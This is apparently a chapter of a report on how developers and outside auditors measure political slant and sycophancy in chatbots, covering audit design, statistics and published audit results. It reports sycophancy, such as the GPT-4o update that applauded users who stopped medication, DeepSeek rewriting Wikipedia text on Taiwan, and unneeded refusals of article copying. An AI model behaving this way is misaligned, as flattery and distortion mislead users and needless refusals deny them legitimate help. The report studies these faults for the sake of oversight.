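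OpenAI's overall score doesn't show which party ChatGPT's answers favour. An average of 0.1 could come from answers that all favour one party, which would be a slant, or from faults that favour each party about equally, which would not. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) complained that the company never defines bias and mostly measures how ChatGPT talks. That is a little harsh, since one of the five faults is selective coverage, but the other four are mostly about how ChatGPT talks.

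Anthropic admits that nobody has an agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. It also has an interest in which definition it picks, since a company that wants government contracts has a reason to prefer one the government likes. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", some months after an executive order on which AI models federal agencies could buy. There is no evidence that this pressure shaped the test.

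What developers choose to test also matters. Anthropic's test mainly covers US politics and assesses one answer at a time, so it would miss a political lean that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI's test excludes web search. When Anthropic asked its own models about the midterms, they searched the web 92% to 95% of the time. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, OpenAI's test omits much of what shapes ChatGPT's answers about candidates.

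Developers also decide what to publish. Anthropic has released its prompts and the grader's instructions, so others can repeat the test, while OpenAI's post shows only a simplified version of its instructions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall reflects new companies and new criteria, so it overstates how much individual developers changed. But the 2025 edition found companies especially secretive about their training data, how people use their models, and the effects of that use, all of which matter for studying epistemic power. IBM scored 95, so a commercial company can disclose far more than most do.

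On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a fault that the company's tests did not cover. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during post-training. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

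The update had passed OpenAI's review. It scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive results. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

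OpenAI deserves some credit for its response. Only it could withdraw the update, and it did so within days, explained its mistake frankly and promised that behavioural problems could block future launches. But it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy internally for some time without measuring it before launch. The flattery was also crude enough for users to see in a single answer, whereas a 60% lean on taxes would not be visible that way.

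### What competition rewards

Competition might push developers to look harder. A dissatisfied user can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini in minutes, and each company has good reason to publicise its rivals' faults. This rivalry partly explains Anthropic's test, which compared Claude with four competitors' models. Anthropic published the results even though two of those models scored slightly higher than Claude.

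Customers can only reward qualities they can observe, however. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using a product. A driver whose garage has needlessly replaced a working part gets back a car that runs well, and may recommend the garage to friends. Customers can see a chatbot's price before they subscribe and judge its speed and tone within days. But a voter may never discover that the chatbot's summary of the tax cap left out the best argument against it. Even if the schools ran short of money five years later, she would not know whether a fairer answer would have changed her vote.

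In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 participants trade in laboratory markets of this kind. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the markets more efficient when sellers could get away with providing less than the buyer needed. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference, while holding them liable for inadequate service helped a great deal. Chatbot companies have no comparable liability for a one-sided answer about tax policy.

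Users may even prefer sycophantic chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended this to politics in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Chatbots that agreed with participants made their views more extreme and more certain. Participants enjoyed these chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. A company that made its chatbot more balanced could therefore lose customers who thought it had become more biased.

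Switching chatbots could also replace one political lean with another. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports a test in which Grok and an OpenAI model had to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the test used its API and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. If the result also applies to the consumer chatbots, a voter who tried several might settle on the one that shared her politics.

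In the Post's test, by contrast, most of the models leaned left, including Arya, which the social media platform Gab promotes as conservative. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leaned left because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or on their outputs. So different brands may offer less variety than they appear to.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices bring together scattered information that no central planner could collect. The philosopher Lisa Herzog, in *Citizen Knowledge* (2023), accepts that markets can do this, but only for some kinds of knowledge and only with the right institutions around them. She thinks democracies also need expert communities and public deliberation, and must look after the "epistemic infrastructure" on which all of these depend. A voter cannot learn from a price which facts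 a chatbot left out. Someone has to find the omissions and tell her before she can take them into account.

Large customers are in a better position than she is, because a company that buys millions of answers can easily check the 194 needed to detect a 60% lean. But a bank will probably test whether its customer-service bot gives the right interest rate, not how the underlying model describes tax policy. A government department might test for political slant, though it has its own views about what would count as neutral.

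Competition would work better if buyers could compare chatbots the way they compare cars by crash-test ratings. Few drivers could measure how well a car protects them, but manufacturers can compete on safety once an independent body has measured it. For chatbots, too, an outside checker would have to do the measuring first.

### A second AI as a guard

The voter could install a tool from a different company that reads every answer her chatbot gives her. It doesn't get tired, and it can check twenty-five factual claims in a few minutes. It can also look for what an answer has left out, which a busy reader rarely does.

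Such tools already catch some errors. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits an answer into statements and checks whether the cited sources support them. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements had no support in its sources. Checks by doctors backed up the tool's findings. A voter could use a similar tool to check whether the county's cost estimate contains the figure the chatbot attributed to it.

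Judging whether a political claim is true is harder. Metaxa and Engler note that standard models are poor fact-checkers but improve greatly with access to a curated database of fact-checks. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact journalists had already checked (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). Web search helped only moderately, even though the journalists' verdicts were available online. The models did far better when given PolitiFact's own summaries. The most reliable AI fact-checker in the experiment therefore depended on journalists having already checked the claims, and it would have had no such help with a new claim about a county tax.

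Accurate verdicts also don't guarantee better-informed readers. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT correctly identified most false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and false headlines more when it was unsure.

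A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. If a chatbot gets 10 of every 100 claims wrong and a checker independently misses a tenth of those errors, one false claim gets through. If the two share so many sources that the checker misses half of the errors, five get through. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so picking a more accurate checker may mean picking a less independent one.

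Anthropic reports that two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic presents this as a sign of consistency. It is one, but two graders with the same blind spot would also agree. The two models' standards also differed in some cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

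An AI judge's rating of an argument can also depend on who appears to be making it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the strength of identical arguments under different organisations' names. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. A civil-rights argument scored almost the same under both names. Loi thinks AI systems should sometimes consider the source, because a group that argues against its usual position may be giving stronger evidence, but objects that the models follow no stated rule about when the source should count. A voter who relied on one to judge the arguments about the tax cap would not know whether a low score was due to the argument or to the group making it.

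Software could still run checks that an individual user can't, such as putting 200 matched questions to her chatbot overnight and counting how many answers lean each way. The Stochastic Parrot, which describes itself as machine-run, tried a smaller version with 36 mirror-image pairs. A judge from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test can't confirm or refute Anthropic's 99% figure.

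Even a checking tool that sent an AI thousands of questions would normally have access to only one person's account, so it would miss any difference between the answers the AI gives a landlord and those it gives a teacher. The maker of a popular checking tool would also gain epistemic power, particularly if browsers turned the tool on by default, so somebody would need to test the tool too.

### What is left for outsiders

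The work could be divided as it is for company accounts. A company draws up its own accounts because it has the records, and an outside auditor examines them against rules that the company did not write. Developers could likewise keep running the large tests that need internal data and early access to a model. Outsiders could question how those tests measure performance and check the results on the product that people actually use, without repeating every test. They could also keep some of their own questions secret. Anthropic has made its prompts public, which makes its test easier to criticise but also allows any developer to train a model to do well on them.

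A second AI could do much of the routine grading if people regularly checked samples of its work. Competition could then give developers a commercial reason to care about the results, because users who can't detect a slant themselves can still compare published scores.

Anthropic is working with the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. That should bring in views the company might have missed. But a review that depends on the company's cooperation cannot replace one that goes ahead whether or not the company agrees.

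Outsiders also have to choose how to measure bias, and their measure may be no better than the developer's. The Post's results rested on one reporter's reading of very short answers. But several groups with different politics can each choose their own measure and criticise one another's. If a taxpayers' association and a teachers' union ran separate tests and both found that a chatbot favoured the tax cap, the voter would have good reason to believe them, even if the developer's test had given it 99%.

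## How can outsiders monitor what AI systems say?

Suppose a taxpayers' association and a teachers' union both want to know how a chatbot answers questions about the property tax cap. Each could run an output audit, which takes seven steps. A poor choice at any step can spoil the result.

### Running an output audit

Auditors start by choosing topics. If they pick their own, they will probably choose ones where they already suspect a slant, which will make the chatbot look worse than it is. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, reduced this risk by taking 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics. They added 20 topics that are sensitive in China because they were also testing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pew studies national and international issues, however, so its list is little help with local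 ones, such as a county's tax cap.

Next, they write the questions. A neutral one might ask what the cap would do. A loaded pair might ask why the county should stop taxing people out of their homes, and why anyone would want to starve its schools. Neutral questions show which way the chatbot leans on its own, while loaded ones show whether it goes along with the user. But two loaded questions are rarely loaded equally, so the auditors may think the chatbot is treating the two sides differently when it is only responding to the wording. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues dealt with this in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) by changing one keyword at a time, for example from "EU election" to "US election".

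Several of that team work for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates large platforms. AI Forensics' *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) describes the group's software, which inserts the names of parties, topics or countries into question templates and translates them. In its first use, the software turned 119 templates into 11,164 prompts. Templates make answers easy to compare, but the questions can sound unlike anything a voter would type. Questionnaires designed to place human voters on a political scale are even further from ordinary use. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) criticises the many studies that give these questionnaires to LLMs instead of testing the tasks people actually use LLMs for.

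Auditors must also decide whether to test the chatbot or the API. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models through APIs during the 2024 US election, because most chatbots limited the number of questions and it was hard to stop earlier questions from influencing later answers without opening new accounts every day. AI Forensics instead wrote software that operates Microsoft's Copilot through a web browser, as a person would. This is slower, but it records what users see. Auditors who test an API should not report the result as a fact about the chatbot.

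Auditors also have to consider the settings in which they ask their questions. Stanusch and colleagues advise opening a private browser window for every question and staying logged out where possible. AI Forensics can route its questions through servers in different countries to see whether location matters. Language can matter a great deal. Copilot refused 93% of one set of questions about the 2024 European Parliament election in English but only 23% in Greek, so an auditor who tested it only in English would have badly misjudged what Greek voters were seeing.

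The fifth step is to repeat each question, since the same question can get different answers by chance. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each one 15 to 25 times. Cen and colleagues found that answers fluctuated from day to day even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's choice of words. An auditor who asks once in May and once in June may report chance variation as a change of policy.

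Someone then has to grade the answers, by hand or with software. If the rules are vague, two graders will apply them differently, and the results will reflect differences between the graders rather than the AI systems' answers. AI Forensics writes a codebook that defines each label and recommends that a second person review every graded answer.

Finally, the auditors decide how much to publish. Others can regrade the AI systems' answers by another standard only if the auditors release them. But the auditors may want to withhold some questions while they are still in use, so that developers cannot train their systems on those questions.

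### Four yardsticks for slant

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias has no agreed definition because neutrality has none. Auditors therefore have to choose a standard to measure against, and their choice can determine the result.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether American states should keep the death penalty. Its 100-word reply gives no verdict. It uses 25 words for supporters' view that some murders deserve death and 60 for opponents' concerns about wrongful convictions, racial disparities and cost. In the last 15, it says that research has not established whether executions deter murder.

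If balance means equal space for both sides, the answer is slanted against the death penalty, by 60 words to 25. This test is simple and hard to manipulate, but it assumes that longer arguments are stronger. The auditor must also decide how to count the remaining 15 words, which take neither side but weaken one of the supporters' best-known arguments.

The answer also matches public opinion poorly. In 2024, Gallup found that 53% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder, but the answer gives supporters only 29% of the words it spends on the two sides. *IssueBench* (2025) makes a similar comparison, using realistic writing requests to measure the positions that models take. On its scale, negative numbers mean opposition and zero means an even split. The models scored between −0.51 and −0.47 on the death penalty, far more opposed than even Democrats, who scored −0.04. Averaged over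 all the issues, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The weakness of this yardstick is that someone has to choose which public to use, and an answer that matches opinion in Texas may not match opinion in Massachusetts. A majority can also be wrong about facts.

The answer does well when judged against expert consensus. Its last 15 words match the 2012 conclusion of a US National Research Council committee that existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raised homicide rates, lowered them or had no effect. But criminologists have no special authority on whether a murderer deserves to die, so expert consensus cannot be used to judge most of the other 85 words. Expert consensus can also conflict with public opinion. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which optimising models for truthfulness gave them a left-leaning bias.

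The remaining option is to ask a politically mixed panel whether an answer is slanted. If four of five death penalty supporters and one of five opponents call an answer slanted, a simple vote is tied. The answer passes if the auditors require a majority on both sides to call it slanted, but fails if they require a majority on both sides to call it fair. They should therefore choose the rule before they see the votes. A panel can pick up tone, which a word count misses. But people tend to see bias in answers they disagree with, as Rathje's experiments with sycophantic chatbots showed.

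The developer could pass the equal-space test by adding 35 words on how executions prevent murders, but the answer would then overstate what the research shows. Adding 35 words about justice for victims' families would balance the space without misstating the research. The standards are hardest to reconcile when one side's main argument is a factual claim that experts reject. A sensible audit would therefore check factual claims against expert evidence, and use equal space or a mixed panel for arguments about values.

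### Why auditors need to keep asking

Metaxa and Engler think one-off audits are no longer enough because AI systems are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised (DEEP).

Systems are dynamic because developers adjust models and system prompts, sometimes without announcing it, and because many chatbots draw on web pages that change. Their answers are also ephemeral. Google's AI summary disappears when the user closes the page, and researchers cannot find out what ChatGPT would have said about the tax cap last March unless someone asked it then. Ephemerality is the strongest of the four reasons, because a monitor that starts after a scandal has no record of what came before.

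The models are also part of larger products. A company may add filters that block certain questions or answers, and a phone may run a smaller model than the one a laptop reaches through the company's servers. Two products advertised as using the same model can therefore behave differently, and either product's behavior can change even if the model doesn't.

Personalisation supports their case less well, because studying it requires accounts with different histories, however often the auditors repeat the test.

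Metaxa and Engler compare longitudinal monitoring to the surveys in which social scientists follow the same people's schooling, family finances or jobs for years. Those surveys became valuable partly because later researchers used them to answer questions nobody had thought of at the start. A complete archive of chatbots' answers could be useful in the same way.

### What two monitoring projects found

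AI Watchman, Metaxa's project with Dai's team, tracks what AI models refuse to say. The team matched their 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles and prompted each model with "repeat after me", followed by the text of an article. They chose Wikipedia because it covers sensitive subjects in a neutral tone, so a model should have little reason to refuse.

Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek refused about 31% of the articles on sensitive Chinese topics. It sometimes replaced the text instead. When given Wikipedia's text on Taiwan, it produced a statement that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China".

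Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusal rate for Israel-related articles did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from zero to 20%, around the time Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. Metaxa and Engler report that the rate returned to its earlier level a week later.

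These percentages come from very few articles. Two abortion articles accounted for the whole rise in GPT-5's refusals, which means the category contained about ten. When GPT-4.1's abortion refusals also rose, Dai's team reran some of its prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused the last of these in the regular rounds. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article used for comparison. The refusals were clearly not a fluke, but the regular rounds had tried each article only once, so the team could not measure precisely how far the refusal rate had moved.

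Copying out articles is also an odd task. Length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, although the model copied out hundreds of articles longer than one it had refused. A model that won't copy out a long article on the history of abortion may still answer a question about it.

Cen and colleagues asked more natural questions. They wrote 573, many of them the kind a voter might ask, and put each to the models in 22 versions, making 12,606 prompts. They asked most of these almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The campaign should affect the answers to some questions, such as who would win, but not to others, such as how the election works or how Kamala Harris had voted before 2024. If a model without web access changes its answers to the latter, something about the model or the test has probably changed.

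To compare thousands of answers, the team converted each into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each answer lay from the average answer to the same question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u is the day's answer and v is the average. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, and grows as the angle between them widens.

The measure showed abrupt and lasting shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Most of them were small. On 24 September, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how people on different incomes would vote. A day later it still declined, but added that lower-income voters might lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican.

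The team also found a way to infer forecasts from the many models that would not predict the winner but would predict exit poll results. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 44% of all voters will give a certain answer. If *h* is Harris's share of the vote and everyone else votes for Trump, then 0.6*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = 0.44, which implies that Harris will get 60%. GPT-4o's predictions for questions about policy issues tended to imply a Harris lead, while those for questions about how well the federal government was working tended to imply a Trump lead. GPT-4o therefore had no consistent hidden forecast, and an auditor who used only one of those questions could have reported a bias towards either candidate.

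### What monitoring cannot prove about causes

Neither project can determine why a model changed. OpenAI announced no new policy on abortion in September 2025. The Texas bill may have prompted the company to act, but when a project tracks 421 topics, some change will nearly always coincide with something in the news. An update to a safety filter for medical instructions could also have caused the change, since GPT-5 cited dosages and procedural details when it refused.

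Cen and colleagues could match only the October shift to a known event, an update to GPT-4o. The shift on 3 September affected both Claude and GPT models, which is strange because two rival companies would be unlikely to make similar changes on the same day. A change in the researchers' own software may explain it. They switched to a different version of Perplexity's model at about that time, though nothing shows that this affected the other models. They traced some odd patterns in the answers of models with web access to their own decision to cut off long answers to save money.

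Monitors could rule out some of these errors by also testing a control, such as a freely downloadable model that they run on their own computer and never update. Any sudden change in its answers would point to a fault in their set-up. To find the cause of a real change in a company's system, they would need the company's records of when it altered the model, the system prompt and the filters.

### A year of monitoring, with numbers

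Suppose the taxpayers' association and the teachers' union agree to monitor six AI systems together. They write 200 prompts, ten on each of 20 topics, and ask each one 20 times a week for a year:

200 prompts × 20 repeats × 6 systems × 52 weeks = 1,248,000 answers

At one cent an answer, that would cost $12,480 before grading. One cent is a reasonable assumption for short answers, since Cen and colleagues' requests to OpenAI cost about 0.7 cents each, including free credits. Longer answers and web searches would cost more. Their whole study cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, with only one attempt per prompt.

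Whether the plan can detect a change is harder to work out. Suppose a system's refusals on tax questions rise from 10% one week to 20% the next. By the standard used earlier for a 60% lean, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, the number of answers needed each week is:

n = [(1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 199

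The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeats of one prompt are not independent evidence about a topic. Ten tax prompts with 20 repeats each are therefore too small a sample, even though 200 answers is just enough by count. If a chatbot refuses a question because it contains the word "evasion", it will probably refuse all 20 times, and the auditors will learn little more from the repeats than from the first refusal.

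Statisticians adjust for this with a number between 0 and 1, written ρ, that measures how similar the repeats are. If there are *k* prompts and *m* repeats of each, the answers are worth this many independent ones:

effective answers = (k × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 200 answers about tax are equivalent to only 19 independent answers. In AI Watchman's reruns, GPT-4.1 refused some articles nearly every time and never refused another, which suggests that 0.5 may be too low. The next table shows what it would take to get the equivalent of 200 independent answers on one topic when ρ is 0.5.

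| Repeats of each prompt | Prompts needed on the topic | Answers per system each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 120 | 600 |
| 20 | 105 | 2,100 |

Asking each prompt 20 times instead of once roughly halves the number of prompts needed but requires more than ten times as many answers. To draw conclusions about a topic, the association and the union would do better to write more prompts and repeat each one less.

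Repeating prompts is still useful because it shows whether a system has changed its response to a particular question. With 20 repeats a week, the monitor has about an 80% chance of noticing if refusals of a single prompt jump from 10% to 50%. Because the auditors use the same ten tax prompts every week, they can become quite sure that the system now treats those ten differently, but they can't assume that its treatment of other tax questions has changed too.

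A large monitor also produces many false alarms. Comparing each week with the one before, for 20 topics and six systems, involves 6,120 comparisons a year. Even if nothing changed, a 5% error rate would produce about 306 apparent changes. The auditors should therefore repeat the test after an alarm, as Dai's team did, before they tell anyone. Repeating it with fresh answers at the same error rate would reduce the 306 false alarms to about 15.

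### Accounts with invented histories

Auditors who use a blank account see what a chatbot tells users it has no information about. To find out what it tells a landlord or a teacher, they need to give it some information about the user.

The easiest way to test whether a model answers different users differently is to include information about the user in the question. Cen and colleagues added sentences such as "I am a Republican", and all the models changed their answers to some extent. When asked about the politics of health care by a supposed Republican, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed Republican priorities. It gave a supposed Democrat much the same facts, but started with what Democrats wanted. However, few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and a chatbot's memory may accumulate information about them without any such statement.

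Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested how ChatGPT's memory of a user's views affects its answers. They opened three new accounts. In one they expressed typical Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, and in another typical Republican views, without naming a party. In the third, they switched memory off and stated no views. They also tested custom instructions, a setting where users can tell ChatGPT about themselves. Then they asked eight questions about other subjects. ChatGPT mentioned the economy and local matters more to the Republican user, and democracy and global matters more to the Democratic user.

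Building the histories was difficult. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated their statements, even up to ten times. It began saving information once they argued for their views and answered its questions. After eight messages about abortion, it saved a long summary of the Democratic user's reasons, then immediately stored a single sentence about gun control. But it saved nothing from the Republican user's eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

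Because each outlook had only one memory account, a difference between the answers could come from the user's politics, the particular conversations ChatGPT remembered, or chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also found that the neutral answers most resembled those for the Democratic user with custom instructions, which they see as consistent with a left lean. But they measured resemblance by the share of words that two answers have in common, and answers can have many words in common and still express different political views.

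A stronger test would use, say, ten landlord accounts and ten teacher accounts, each with its own separately written history, and ask the chatbot about the tax cap from every account. If the landlords' answers differ more from the teachers' than from one another, occupation is probably the cause. Such a test would take a lot of work, and a company's terms of use may forbid it. The results would also depend on how realistically the auditors write the landlords' histories. Real people tell chatbots about their children, illnesses and holidays as well as their rental flats, and any of that might influence an answer.

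### Grading a million answers

At one minute per answer, a person would need 20,800 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to grade all 1,248,000 answers, so software has to do most of the grading.

The simplest method is to search for telltale phrases. Dai and colleagues read each model's first round of answers and listed the phrases it used when it refused, such as "I'm sorry, but". The list caught every refusal in that round. GPT-5 used different phrases, so they had to write an almost entirely new list. The old one would have missed refusals in the new wording and exaggerated the fall in refusals. GPT-5 also often offers a summary or leaves out a passage where an older model would have refused, and AI Watchman does not count this as a refusal. The drop in refusals from 3.9% to 1.2% may therefore overstate how much more GPT-5 will say.

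A second LLM can handle such cases better because it can judge what an answer does as well as how it is worded. Cen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini read answers to questions such as which candidate was most trustworthy, and score how far each answer pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, someone else or nobody. This saved a lot of labour, but an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's models along with their rivals. Auditors could reduce the risk of bias by using graders from two or three companies and having people read the answers on which the graders disagree.

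They also need to check the grader against people. To estimate its accuracy to within about three percentage points, if it is right around 90% of the time, two people should grade some 400 randomly chosen answers without seeing its verdicts. Simple agreement can be misleading, though. If a chatbot refuses 10% of questions, a useless grader that never reports a refusal will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

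κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the useless grader, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so κ is 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement. When refusals are rare, a random sample of 400 answers might contain only a few, so the auditors should also check extra answers that the grader flagged as refusals.

When graders judge slant, the direction of their errors matters as much as the number. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) describes a useful design in which ChatGPT judged the political leaning of news articles that already had labels, including 1,022 sets of three articles about the same event, one each from the left, the centre and the right. If a grader mistakes centrist articles for right-wing ones more often than for left-wing ones, it will also tend to find a rightward slant in balanced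 answers. Human graders may have such leanings too, so a validation study should report the grades from supporters and opponents of the tax cap separately, as well as the average.

The grader can also change during the year, since it is an AI system too. The auditors should use a fixed version and give it the same few hundred human-graded answers every month. If its grades for those answers change, they will know the grader is at fault, not the chatbot. When the company retires that version, the auditors can have the new one regrade the whole archive, provided they have kept every answer.

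## What have outside audits found?

Newsrooms, watchdogs, companies, universities and public bodies have audited the best-known chatbots, many in the months before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Most found many errors, but they disagree about how many, and some of their results on political slant look contradictory.

### Newsrooms and broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs in 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 45% of the answers had a significant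 problem and 20% had major inaccuracies. Library Learning Space adds that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution.

The 45% figure combines very different faults. If a chatbot reports a court ruling correctly but credits the wrong broadcaster, the reader still learns what the court decided. The 20% figure is a better starting point for judging how often chatbots get the news wrong.

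In a press release, the EBU (2025) called the problem systemic and said it was not tied to any language, market or assistant. The audit's figures only partly support this. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so a Gemini user could have halved her share of bad answers by switching to another assistant. Results had also improved somewhat since the BBC's first test, published in February 2025. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which is necessary because the 2025 figures are a poor guide to the models people use now.

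The Washington Post's 30-word test of political slant, from June 2026, was much smaller. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post queried six models through their APIs, without personalisation. Business Today gives the results for four companies:

| Company | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
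| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Each of the twelve figures matches a whole number of answers out of 30, after rounding, so the Post probably classified about 30 answers per model. With so few answers, Anthropic's 43% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 61%, and the test can't show whether Claude or Grok gave more left-only answers. The gap between OpenAI and Google is far too wide to be due to chance.

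Evidence alone cannot justify some of the one-sided answers. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy, which is partly a question of what people think is fair.

### Watchdogs and companies

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, checks whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its testers play characters such as a concerned parent or a voter looking for information. Lawfare reports that in NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, ten leading models repeated stories from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. The models failed to identify sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda. In a later series of audits covering a wider range of false claims, chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*.

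The chatbots' false-claims rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, partly because they stopped refusing to answer. They gave no answer to 31% of the prompts in 2024 but answered all of them a year later. Among the prompts they answered, the rate rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. They also corrected more of the false claims, 65% compared with 51%. A company could reduce its chatbot's false-claims rate to zero by making it refuse every prompt.

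NewsGuard's audits also test only claims that its analysts already know to be false, so the 35% figure is not the share of all chatbot answers that are wrong. The results also depend on which falsehoods the testers choose. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested false narratives spread by foreign states and found that chatbots mostly disputed them. The AI summaries above search results did worse but still disputed them more often than not.

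In September 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election prompts to examine the sources behind their answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The prompts involved twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, was behind one of the publications targeting Alaska's Senate race, but the publication's name, The Alaska Navigator, did not reveal the connection.

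NewsGuard found that chatbots cited partisan sites in 48.2% of answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more at the time. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7. Most other differences between chatbots are too small to mean much, and Copilot and Claude were one answer apart. The main weakness is that the prompts involved these particular sites, so ordinary voters probably see them less than 48.2% of the time. Citing a partisan site also doesn't make an answer wrong, since the site can still report something like a polling date correctly.

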